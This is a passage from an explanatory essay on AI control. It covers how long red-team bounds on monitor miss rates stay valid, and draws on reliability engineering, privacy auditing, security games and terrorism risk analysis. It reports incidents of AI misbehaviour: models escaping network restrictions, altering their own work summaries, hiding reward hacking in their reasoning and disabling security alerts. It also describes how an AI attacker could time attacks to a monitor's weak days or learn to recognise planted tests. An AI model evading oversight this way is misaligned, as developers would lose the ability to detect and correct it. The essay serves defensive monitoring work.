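From the first row to the last, the attacker gets steadily better at single steps, but the chance of a complete attack rises about a thousandfold. A red team that records only complete attacks would see almost none until late in this process. It can get an earlier warning by recording how many steps each attempt completes.

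AISI's result is limited evidence about monitors. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that the network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders responding to alarms. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

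The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, made the same distinction. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's deputy technology chief said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. So the test measures how well models break into a network, and their ability to get past an alert monitor may grow more slowly. But AISI regards the scores as a minimum, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

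Attackers can also become more dangerous without getting more skilful. A median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the same money now buys about two and a half times as many runs. The NCSC has seen a similar change in real attacks since September 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but gave attackers no new abilities. If a monitor misses 1% of independent attempts, going from 10 attempts to 25 raises the chance of at least one success from 9.6% to 22%. The upper bound on the success rate of a single attempt still holds, but an estimate of total risk that assumed 10 attempts is now too low.

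### Setting an expiry date

The obvious remedy is to give each red-team result an expiry date. To choose one, suppose the team is $k$ times as capable as the attackers on some scale, and the attackers' capability doubles every $T$ months. The team's lead lasts for

$$T \log_2 k \text{ months}.$$

With a doubling time of six months, a fourfold lead runs out after a year, and an eightfold lead lasts only six months longer. Testing more often is therefore likely to be cheaper than building an ever stronger red team.

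Nobody has a reliable scale for $k$, though, and attackers may improve in jumps when a new model comes out. So the date is better used as a backstop for gradual change. The NCSC has set a similar backstop for computer security, advising organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. In December 2026, that ruled out even some analyses less than a year old.

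Sudden changes call for a re-test whatever the date, and the type of change determines what evaluators have to repeat:

| Event | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new version of the AI system being watched | The red team is at least as strong as the attacker, and the monitor can interpret the system's behaviour | The whole exercise, with the new version's abilities on the red team |
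| An update to the monitor or its threshold | The old best attack is still the best | The old attacks, then a fresh search |
| New tools, permissions or kinds of task | The test covered everything the system can do | A search for attacks that use them |
| New reviewers, longer shifts or fewer planted tests | The reviewers catch as much as before | Hidden tests during ordinary work |
| An incident that used an untested route | The list of routes is complete enough | A revised list and tests of the new route |

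Some changes happen without any such event, like the steady growth in Claude Code users who let commands run without review. Evaluators can notice these changes only in live data.

An expiry date also needs a consequence, because a developer that can keep the system in full use after that date has little reason to pay for another test. A rule could require the developer to remove the system's most dangerous permissions, or to stop using the system, until it has a new result.

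OpenAI accepted such delays in 2026, although incidents prompted them. In August it kept a significant number of jobs on hold until it had moved them to more secure environments. In September a model in training got around its network restrictions, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The same article says that OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and accepts that this slows its releases.

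OpenAI's testing is also spread over time. In November it described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* covers a December 3 statement about how the company tests whether models behave as intended. OpenAI uses fixed tests to compare generations of models, and uses AI agents to look for problems those tests miss. It cautions that what the agents find depends on their methods, access and resources, and doesn't show how often the problems occur in real use.

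Red-team results from different years are hard to compare. Suppose the red team's best attack evades the monitor 6% of the time one year and 10% the next. The monitor may have become worse, or the red team may have improved. Evaluators can separate these effects by also running last year's attacks on the current monitor and this year's attacks on a saved copy of the old one.

Outside evaluators who stay longer may notice changes that a short exercise would miss. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations that will work inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will look at whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model secretly working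 against its developers. Their reports are still to come.

### Safety cases that stay open

Specialists in older safety-critical industries want re-testing to be part of the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. It argues that most safety cases for AI focus on the decision to deploy and rely too heavily on developers finding no problems at that point. It contrasts this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence.

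For a monitor, this approach would mean recording the assumptions behind each red-team figure, such as the version of the classifier or the length of a reviewer's shift. When one of them changes, the people responsible can see which part of the argument to repair. Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case can otherwise become a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made. A fixed yearly re-test could also become one if evaluators only repeated last year's attacks.

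### How much can an old result say about a new monitor?

Developers may update a monitor far more often than they can repeat a full test, so they will want to reuse some of the old evidence. Engineers face the same problem when they replace the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The old software may have worked well for years, while the new version is supposed to be better but has almost no operating record.

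Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how much an assessor can safely claim in this situation. They measure reliability by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when it has to act. For a monitor, a demand is an attempted attack and a failure is an attack it misses.

The assessor states two beliefs. With confidence $1-\alpha$, the old system's failure probability is at most $p$. With confidence $c$, the new system is no worse than the old one. By the union bound, both statements are true with probability at least $c-\alpha$ (provided that $c$ is larger than $\alpha$), and the new system's failure probability is then at most $p$. In every other case, a cautious assessor assumes that the new system always fails. Its expected failure probability is therefore at most

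$$(c-\alpha)\,p + 1-(c-\alpha) = 1-(c-\alpha)(1-p).$$

Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 0.1% of demands. The worst case for the new one then depends on $c$ and on how many tests it has passed without a failure:

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Before any test | After 10 passed tests | After 1,000 passed tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 11% | 0.51% | 0.104% |
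| 99% | 2.1% | 0.17% | 0.101% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 0.14% | 0.100% |

In the first row, a 10% doubt about the new version makes the old record nearly useless before testing, but ten passed tests reduce the worst case from 11% to about 0.5%. A system that fails every time can't pass a single test, so a few tests rule out the most extreme possibilities. Developers who update their monitors often may therefore be able to recover much of the value of the old evidence with a short test of each new version.

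More tests can't bring the figure below 0.1%, because the assessor never claimed that either system was better than that. The limit disappears if the assessor is confident enough that the old system never fails. Engineers can sometimes argue this for simple shutdown software, but it is hard to imagine a convincing argument for an AI monitor.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against a shortcut that seems cautious. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might apply their beliefs about the old system unchanged to the new one, then update them with the new test results. This can make the new system look safer than the evidence justifies.

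Suppose an old monitor is equally likely to have a miss rate of 0.1% or 40%. The developer makes an update that would leave a 0.1% miss rate unchanged but cut a 40% miss rate to 10%. The new monitor is no worse than the old one in either case, and it catches all ten attacks in a test.

| Starting belief about the new monitor | Chance that it is the bad kind, after ten catches | Expected miss rate |
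| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% or 40% (copied from the old monitor) | 0.6% | 0.34% |
| 0.1% or 10% (correct) | 26% | 2.7% |

The shortcut underestimates the expected miss rate by a factor of about eight. Ten catches in a row are strong evidence that a monitor doesn't miss 40% of attacks, but a monitor that misses 10% would still catch ten in a row about a third of the time. The update has made the weakness harder to detect because it turned a terrible monitor into a mediocre one.

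These calculations require the test attacks to be a fair sample of what the monitor will face, and the new version to do the same job in the same environment. They also treat the results as independent, although *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops bounds without that assumption. An AI attacker might look for the attacks that a new monitor misses, whereas the way a reactor overheats doesn't adapt to the weaknesses of its new software.

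So the method can help a developer judge how a new monitor performs against a fixed mix of known attacks, but setting a ceiling still requires a new search for the best attack. The method is also poorly suited to cases where the monitored AI system changes at the same time, because the monitor's task then changes too. If possible, a developer should update one, re-test, and only then update the other.

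## How much does worst-case planning overstate the risk?

Re-testing keeps a worst-case figure up to date, but the figure may still be far above the actual risk. Its looseness is the ratio

$$\text{looseness} = \frac{\text{bound}}{\text{actual risk}}.$$

In the earlier example of a 20% ceiling and attackers who never get beyond the 2% route, the looseness is 10. A ratio below 1 would mean the figure wasn't a bound. Calculating the ratio exactly requires knowing the actual risk, but evaluators can work out where the excess comes from.

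### Small exaggerations that multiply

Looseness can come from the red team's extra knowledge, from assuming that the monitor is always in its worst condition, and from adding up a ceiling for every attempt as though each were a fresh chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system tries to run nearly the same command ten times, so that all ten attempts succeed or all fail:

| What the figure assumes | Chance of at least one success |
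| --- | --- |
| A real attacker in ordinary conditions | 1% |
| The attacker also knows the monitor's instructions | 2% |
| The monitor is also at its worst every time | 6% |
| The ten attempts also count separately | 60% |

Exaggerations by factors of 2, 3 and 10 multiply, so the worst-case estimate overstates the risk by a factor of 60. The last row uses the union bound. The tighter formula for independent attempts would lower that row's figure only to 46%.

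Evaluators can undo any of these steps, but they have to assume something about the attacker each time. If they take away the red team's inside knowledge, they assume that the monitor's instructions will never leak. If they score the monitor in ordinary conditions, they assume that the attacker can't wait for a tired reviewer. If they count ten attempts as one, they assume that the attacker won't vary the command. Against a patient, well-informed and inventive attacker, the true risk could be 46% or more, and the 60% bound would barely overstate it.

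### A decision with a 1% limit

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance of serious harm from using an AI system for a year. A worst-case analysis puts the chance at no more than 5%, and the best estimate is 0.2%. That estimate includes a guess at how likely an attack is, which is also hard to judge for terrorism. The developer would release the system based on the estimate but not the bound.

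To compare the two possible mistakes, say that the limit marks the point where the expected harm cancels out the benefit of a year's use. The harm then counts as 100 times the benefit. With that benefit as one unit, the expected results are:

| | Actual risk is 0.2% | Actual risk is 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release the system | +0.8 | −4 |
| Hold it back | 0 | 0 |

Wrongly holding the system back forfeits 0.8 units, while wrongly releasing it costs 4, five times as much. If $p$ is the chance that the actual risk is 5%, releasing comes out ahead on average as long as

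$$0.8\,(1-p) > 4p, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \tfrac16.$$

So the developer can defend the release if it can show that $p$ is below one in six. The data behind the 0.2% aren't enough to show this, because they can't rule out a patient attacker.

The developer can also restrict the system until the bound meets the limit. If the 5% comes from five attempts at 1% each, ending the system's access after the first caught attempt brings the bound down to 1%. If the estimate was right, the restriction was unnecessary, but the developer may still lose much less from it than from a year without the system.

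If an upper bound on the risk is below the limit, it doesn't matter how much the bound overstates the risk. With an upper bound of 0.8%, the system meets the 1% limit whether the actual risk is 0.8% or 0.01%. If the upper bound is above 1%, the actual risk could still be on either side of the limit, so showing that the system fails requires separate evidence that the risk is above 1%.

### Privacy, where researchers have a ceiling and a floor

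Researchers in differential privacy can measure both. Differential privacy is a mathematical promise about programs that compute something from personal data, for example by training an AI model on medical records. Anyone who sees the result should learn almost the same thing whether or not the data included one particular person. A parameter called epsilon, $\varepsilon$, sets how close "almost" has to be. For any set of possible results,

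$$P(\text{result} \mid \text{person included}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{result} \mid \text{person left out}) + \delta,$$

and the same holds with "included" and "left out" swapped. The $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. Leaving it aside, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that the data included someone can become at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ sure:

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest ratio of probabilities | Most that the attacker can be sure |
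| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.31 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

The usual way to train a neural network with this promise is DP-SGD. It limits how far any one example can change the model in each training step and adds random noise to each update. Researchers can then prove an upper bound on $\varepsilon$ that holds for every possible attacker.

A low ceiling makes the model less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The best classifiers were right 60% of the time with an $\varepsilon$ of about 1 and needed an $\varepsilon$ of about 8 to pass 80%. Classifiers without privacy protection exceed 99%. Developers therefore have good reason to hope the proven ceilings are loose. Some researchers have trained models with an $\varepsilon$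 of 100,000, which guarantees practically no privacy, because the models seemed private when tested.

Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) tested this hope in *Adversary Instantiation* by playing the attacker. In each round of their game, the attacker picks two datasets that differ in one example. A trainer trains a model on one of them without revealing which, and the attacker guesses. The attacker's error rates over about 1,000 rounds give a lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

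When the proven ceiling on $\varepsilon$ was 4, a realistic attacker that could only query the finished model established a floor of 0.31 on the photographs. The small number of rounds explains part of this gap. The attacker correctly detected the extra example 1.7% of the time and gave a false alarm 0.2% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 8.5, which would imply an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.1, but both rates are uncertain, and using the cautious ends of their error ranges lowers the figure to 0.31. Even an attacker who guessed right in all 1,000 rounds could have shown only that $\varepsilon$ was at least 5.6.

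Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker more of the powers that the proof assumes. The attacker could plant a specially designed example, watch the model after every training step, change the planted example during training, and finally write its own changes into the model and choose the entire dataset. Watching every step helped only slightly. With all the powers together, the floor rose to 3.6, close to the ceiling of 4. The attacker achieved this by choosing data that the model already labelled perfectly and setting the learning rate to zero, so the model learned nothing. The proof covers this case even though no developer would train a model that way.

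So the ceiling was nearly exact for the attacker it assumes. For the realistic attacker, Nasr and colleagues thought the gap could mean either that the ceiling was too pessimistic or that the attack was too weak. Later audits suggest that weak attacks explain a good part of the gap. According to Modi and colleagues, auditors have since come within about 30% of the ceiling under many different assumptions about the attacker. In some of these audits, the attacker sees only the finished model and can plant only an ordinary image.

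Auditors have also become much more efficient. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) presents a method that reaches 63% to 84% of the theoretical limit with a single training run, although its auditor can look inside the model. The method gets a higher floor from 100 planted examples than rival methods get from nearly 2,500.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 papers, looking for audits that need only a run or two, leave the program unmodified and match the ceiling. They found such audits only for simple programs, not for DP-SGD. Their standard is stricter than that of Modi and colleagues, who count a floor within 30% of the ceiling as nearly tight, because they want the two to be equal.

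Adding up the loss from each step can make a bound far too high, as the history of the DP-SGD proof shows. Summing the privacy loss from every training step gives an $\varepsilon$ far above 10,000, while a better way of combining the steps gives a value below 10 for the same program. A monitor's bound can fall in the same way when evaluators account for the links between attempts.

A measured floor can also show that a claimed ceiling is too low. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) compares the two numbers and treats a floor above the ceiling as evidence that the program does not provide the promised privacy. This comparison works even if nobody has found the mistake. Such mistakes are common in practice, and Annamalai and colleagues list many programs whose bugs weakened or destroyed the promised privacy.

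A low floor is harder to interpret. Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that removes training examples with unusual scores, and they proved that the ceiling stays the same. A broad set of existing audits then gave a floor close to zero. However, auditors usually plant a mislabelled or odd-looking example, which the filter is good at removing. Modi and colleagues accept that either the filtered method leaks less than the proof allows or the audits miss some of the leakage. Even examples designed to beat the filter gave lower floors than without it, but a better-designed example might reveal more leakage. Similarly, when a monitor catches every planted test, the monitor may be reliable or the tests may be too easy to catch.

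Monitors have no such proof, so a red team's figure corresponds to the auditors' lower bound. If someone had used the 0.31 as an upper bound on $\varepsilon$, an attacker with full powers would have exceeded it by a factor of more than eleven.

### Guarding gates against people

Privacy audits show how loose a bound is, but not whether a planner would do better with a model of the attacker. Researchers have tested the second question with security games. In the usual version, three guards protect eight gates, based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. People play the attacker online for small payments. They see how likely each gate is to have a guard and what each side stands to win or lose there, then pick one gate to attack.

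Some planners predict the attacker's choice with a model called quantal response. If $U_t$ is the attacker's expected payoff at gate $t$, the model gives

$$P(\text{attacks gate } t) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_t}}{\sum_s e^{\lambda U_s}}.$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, the attacker picks a gate at random, and as $\lambda$ grows, it picks the best gate more often. The planner estimates $\lambda$ from past games and places the guards to do well against an attacker with that $\lambda$.

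A rival method called MATCH assumes that the attacker will choose the gate that is best for itself, but limits the damage if it chooses another, without trying to predict its mistakes. The setting $\beta$ controls that limit. With $\beta = 1$, if the attacker loses 2 points by making a mistake, the defender may end up at most 2 points worse off than planned. With $\beta = 0$, MATCH gives the same guarantee as a full worst-case plan. With a very large $\beta$, it plans for a perfectly rational attacker. The experiments used $\beta = 1$, so they tested a compromise and not the pure worst case.

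A perfectly rational attacker isn't necessarily the worst case here, because the attacker and defender value the gates differently. An attacker who blunders may hit a gate that is worth little to the attacker but a great deal to the defender. Evaluators of a monitor should therefore define the worst case by the harm an attack would do, regardless of the attacker's goal.

Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, compared six planning methods in 5,956 games with 253 people, who had full, limited or no information about the guards' plan. This two-page summary gives no scores, but a longer paper with the same title directly compares MATCH and quantal response in 8,823 games with 363 people. The games used 104 sets of rewards and penalties. Pita and colleagues took four of these from earlier research and selected the other 100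 from 1,000 candidates, which ranged from cases where the two methods placed the guards almost identically to cases where they differed widely.

MATCH beat quantal response in two of the four older settings, and the other two showed no significant difference. In the 100 new settings, MATCH won 42 and lost 6. Quantal response's predictions didn't fit people's choices in 83 of those 100. This hurt its performance, because a planner who expects few attacks on a gate leaves it nearly unguarded and loses heavily if people attack it anyway. Even in the 17 settings where its predictions were compatible with the data, quantal response won only 3.

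Pita and colleagues also retested quantal response in 15 settings, estimating $\lambda$ afresh for each. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value learned in one setting could be badly wrong in another. MATCH won 8 of these settings and lost none. However, all 15 came from the 42 settings that MATCH had already won, so they were a hard test for quantal response.

### A better model of the attacker

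A year later the result went the other way. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, ran 11,102 games with 547 people and a new model of how attackers choose. They suspected that people don't calculate expected payoffs but use a rough score, such as

$$-9.85 \times \text{chance of a guard} + 0.37 \times \text{reward} + 0.15 \times \text{penalty},$$

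where the penalty is a negative number. This score replaces $\lambda U_t$ in the quantal response formula. With these weights, raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points makes a gate about 63% less attractive relative to the others, and it takes almost three extra points of reward to make up for that.

Nguyen and colleagues learned the weights from only 33 people who had each played ten games. The new model fitted 51 of the 100 settings from the earlier study, compared with 8 for the old one. The planners then tested it against MATCH in 22 settings with ordinary online workers, and again with people who were serving or had served in an Israeli intelligence unit. They also tried a larger game with 24 targets and 9 guards:

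| Model and attackers | Model won | No significant difference | MATCH won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model, online workers (Pita and colleagues) | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| New model, online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| New model, intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| New model, larger game | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| New model, larger game, weights learned again | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The new model's lead shrank against the experts, whose choices were somewhat closer to perfect rationality (an estimated $\lambda$ of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers). But the planners had learned the weights from online workers, so the lead may have shrunk because the experts were different rather than better. Relearning the weights restored most of the lead in the larger game, but Nguyen and colleagues had too few experts to relearn the weights from them. Even against the experts, planning for a perfectly rational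 attacker did worse than the new model in all 22 settings, and significantly worse in 19.

The results were much closer when MATCH also used what the new model had learned about attackers. Nguyen and colleagues used the model to choose $\beta$ and to estimate how much an attacker would lose by making a mistake. The model then outperformed MATCH in only 5 of the 22 settings and did worse in 3. Much of the model's earlier advantage therefore probably came from knowing more about the attackers, and a planner can use that knowledge while still guarding against surprises.

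### Attackers who come back

In all those games, the planners faced attackers who could not learn systematically from earlier rounds. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) had the same people play five rounds over several weeks. The participants played poachers placing a snare in one of 25 areas of a wildlife park, while nine rangers each protected one area. On average, 38 people completed all five rounds for each combination of planning method and park map.

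Everyone faced a full worst-case plan in the first round because the planners had no data yet. This plan, called maximin, minimizes the defender's worst expected loss. One group continued to face it in later rounds. For the other groups, the planners fitted a model to the earlier rounds and used it to move the rangers.

In the second round, all three models from earlier research did significantly worse than maximin. On one map, the defender's average score was −5.26 with a version of Nguyen and colleagues' model and −0.18 with maximin. On another, this model's total score passed maximin's only in the fifth round. The other two models never caught up.

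Kar and colleagues found that the poachers learned from their own results. After a success, 75% of them attacked a similar kind of area in the next round, compared with 52% after a failure. The older models used only data on where people had attacked, not on whether the attacks had worked. The planners' data also covered only the few levels of protection that the poachers had seen in the first round, so recruiting more poachers wouldn't have shown how they would react to other levels.

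One early fit even implied that rangers attracted poachers. A planner who believed this would station rangers in the same places every time and leave the other areas unguarded. Kar and colleagues noticed the problem and adjusted for how people misjudge probabilities before using the models to place any rangers. In a real park, a less experienced planner might have acted on the early fit.

They also built a model, SHARP, in which areas become more attractive to attackers after successful attacks and less attractive after failures. SHARP gives this adjustment only a quarter of its full weight after the first round and raises it to full weight after the fourth. It beat the older models in every round. A version that used full weight from the start did worse, so part of the improvement came from giving early data less weight. In the second round on the map with the −5.26, when planners knew least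 about the attackers, SHARP scored −0.10, only slightly better than maximin, the worst-case plan.

### How far this applies to AI attackers

The people in these experiments were not very good attackers, even though they could see the odds at every gate. A capable AI system may come much closer to the best choice, which would leave less looseness for a model to remove. The earlier example of three routes with miss rates of 2%, 6% and 20% shows the effect. If an attacker chooses among them by quantal response, with the miss rate in percentage points as its payoff, the results are:

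| $\lambda$ | How often it picks the 20% route | Its average success rate | Looseness of the 20% ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 9.3% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 71% | 15.4% | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 98% | 19.7% | 1.01 |

The values of $\lambda$ depend on the scale of the payoffs, so they aren't comparable with those of the online workers and experts. An evaluator who models an unskilled attacker can correctly report an estimate of half the ceiling. But if the next version of the AI system chooses better, that estimate will be too low by a factor of two, while the ceiling will still be valid and almost exact.

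On the other hand, a real AI system may know less than the people in the games, who saw every gate, every payoff and the chance of meeting a guard. A monitor's weak points are usually hidden, so even a skilled system might choose badly until it had learned more about the monitor. During that time, a worst-case bound that assumes full knowledge could greatly overstate the risk. It is hard to say how long that would last, especially if many copies of the system can share what they learn.

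The planners also watched hundreds of people attack and knew the result of every attempt, which AI developers can't do yet. Even the new model, which needed data from only 33 people, was fitted to real choices to attack, and a red team's choices may be a poor substitute. The games also had a complete list of targets, so no attacker could win by finding one that wasn't on it.

Finally, the researchers scored each plan by its average result over many attackers. This is sensible for patrols that lose a few animals each month, since a bad week can be made up later. But averaging favours plans based on models that are usually right over plans that limit the damage when a model is wrong. A developer trying to prevent a single catastrophe would have to give the rare failures far more weight, and a plan that limits the damage could then be the better choice even if it lost in most of the 22 settings.

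## What can estimates over time add?

Unlike the planners in the security games, an AI developer mostly sees only the attacks its monitor catches. If the monitor catches ten in a month, the AI system may have made ten attempts or 1,000, so the catch rate could be 100% or 1%.

### Catches without a total

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six incident reports in September 2026. In one, an unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its own work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI found 27 instances of this but warned that the reports don't show how often its models misbehave. Calculating a catch rate from those 27 instances would require knowing how many altered summaries went unnoticed.

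Trends in catches are just as ambiguous. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks its monitors' flags while a model goes through reinforcement learning. Suppose the number of flags falls by half:

| | Attempts | Catch rate | Flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First month | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Second month, if the model behaves better | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| Second month, if the monitor catches less | 50 | 40% | 20 |

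The last row describes a real possibility. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting flaws in their rewards while writing reasoning that hides this. OpenAI therefore leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags the model, so that training doesn't teach it to hide what it is doing.

Developers can also look for misses, as OpenAI does by reviewing a random 5% of the activity that its first layer lets through. Suppose that layer flags 60 real problems in a month and the random sample turns up three more. Because the sample covers 5% of the activity, three misses suggest about 60 in total, so the layer caught roughly half of the problems. With only three cases, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 25% to 83%. The review also finds only the misses that the second layer recognises, and any single missed attack has a 95% chance of not being sampled.

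Users provide another signal. OpenAI has described a method that searches conversations for signs that a model failed its user, including some that the user didn't notice. This can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. But it might miss an agent that stole data while finishing its task, because the user could still be satisfied.

None of these methods helps with an attacker that behaves well until one decisive attempt. An evaluator who starts out 10% sure that a system is such an attacker should still be 10% sure after a year of good behavior, because a harmless system would have behaved just as well.

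### The same dispute about terrorists

Terrorism analysts had a similar argument around 2010. The US Department of Homeland Security had assessed bioterrorism risk by giving fixed probabilities to terrorists' choices, much as an engineer would to a valve failure. In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, criticised this method because terrorists can change their plans in response to defences.

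Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities in 2010. They held that a probability about a terrorist depends on what the analyst knows, just like a probability about a machine, and they favoured this formula:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attack}) \times \text{consequence}.$$

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, objected that an attacker, unlike a valve, can read a risk assessment and respond to it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. It avoids the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they look too hard. It then chooses the third, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker used it to decide. A different attacker might trust the ranking and choose the top attack. The experts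 would then be right, but a random ranking would have been right too, because the attacker would have followed it just the same.

Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do its own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. A success kills a million people if nobody has prepared for it. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. Their numbers imply these expected deaths:

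| Defence | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker finds out whether B would work | Attacker finds out about both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy, against B only | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light, against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who expects the attacker to choose B, the better bet given what is known now, will put everything into defending against B. This is the right choice only in the first column. An attacker who discovers that B would fail will switch to A, which the defender has left undefended. When the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss, which here is to defend lightly against both.

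In their numbers, the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% in the first column to 72% in the last, because the attacker strikes less often but succeeds whenever it does. These figures don't support their claim that the last column is the defender's lowest risk, which they base on the attacker giving up when it learns that neither plan would work.

Past records can mislead a defender as well. Brown and Cox invented these figures for two types of attack:

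| Attackers | Type A succeeded | Type B succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type B works better for both groups of attackers, but the totals in the first row misleadingly make type A look four times as dangerous because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. If the defender strengthens its defences against type A and the attackers switch to type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. A developer could make the same mistake by pooling attacks from weak and strong AI models.

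Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that another method would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't consider what they don't know, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

Brown and Cox showed that fixed attack probabilities can lead a defender to the wrong choice, but not how often this happens in practice. Their remedy also depends on a list of what the attacker might know, which can be incomplete, just as a list of attack routes can. Ezell and colleagues reasonably argued that officials must divide a limited budget somehow, and that no single method was likely to be enough. But they didn't show that experts' probabilities predict attacks.

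A monitor's miss rate is part of the middle factor in the formula, and even that factor depends on how patient the attacker is. Suppose the miss rate changes daily and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Tests at random times would measure an average of 10%. But an attacker that can see the rate and waits for a day at 18% or more will succeed 19% of the time, after an average wait of ten days.

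### Planted tests

With planted tests, evaluators know the number of attempts because they made them. If they plant 20 imitation attacks in a week and the monitor catches 19, its catch rate for those attacks is 95%. If the monitor starts flagging less but still catches the same share of planted attacks, the AI system is probably making fewer attempts, at least of the kinds planted.

They can also show whether the monitor is running at all. When an agent switches off the security alerts, as one of OpenAI's agents did, the lack of alerts looks like good behaviour. Evaluators would notice the problem if a planted attack that should have reached a responder's screen never appeared there.

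Estimates over time apply only to the kinds of attack that evaluators plant. Suppose a developer relies on a 5% ceiling on the miss rate because the red team's best attack gets through 5% of the time. Evaluators should plant harmless copies of that attack. If the miss rate for the copies rises well above 5%, the ceiling no longer holds. If evaluators plant only easier attacks, the measured miss rate might stay at 1% while the rate for the best attack doubles.

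An AI monitor may also learn to recognise the imitations. OpenAI warns that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. If a new monitor gets better at spotting imitations but no better at spotting real attacks, its measured catch rate will still rise.

OpenAI found a related problem when it compared models' behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. Contrary to what many people would expect, models prone to second-guessing a test's purpose obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. Planted tests may likewise be more reliable for spotting a change in a monitor than for measuring its exact catch rate.

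### How soon would an alarm go off?

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a warning system. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a US military project to forecast political crises. Simple models that relied heavily on past events came close to the project's target of 80% accuracy, but models of this kind miss every conflict that starts or ends. Similarly, someone who always predicts that a monitor will do as well next week as this week will be right until the monitor gets worse, which is when a warning is needed.

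Suppose evaluators plant 20 tests a week, and the monitor's catch rate falls from 95% to 85%. They should expect one miss a week before the fall and three a week after it. But a monitor that still catches 95% will miss three or more tests in about 8% of weeks by chance. If the evaluators raised an alarm each time, they would have about four false alarms a year.

The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from week to week. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control in factories. Evaluators keep a running score and update it after each test by the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the result at the worse catch rate divided by its probability at the normal one:

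$$\text{miss: } \ln\frac{0.15}{0.05} = +1.099, \qquad \text{catch: } \ln\frac{0.85}{0.95} = -0.111.$$

One miss therefore outweighs nearly ten catches. If the score would drop below zero, the evaluators set it to zero, so that a long good record can't hide a later decline. They raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $h$. The average number of tests between false alarms is then at least $e^h$, so a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 tests gives

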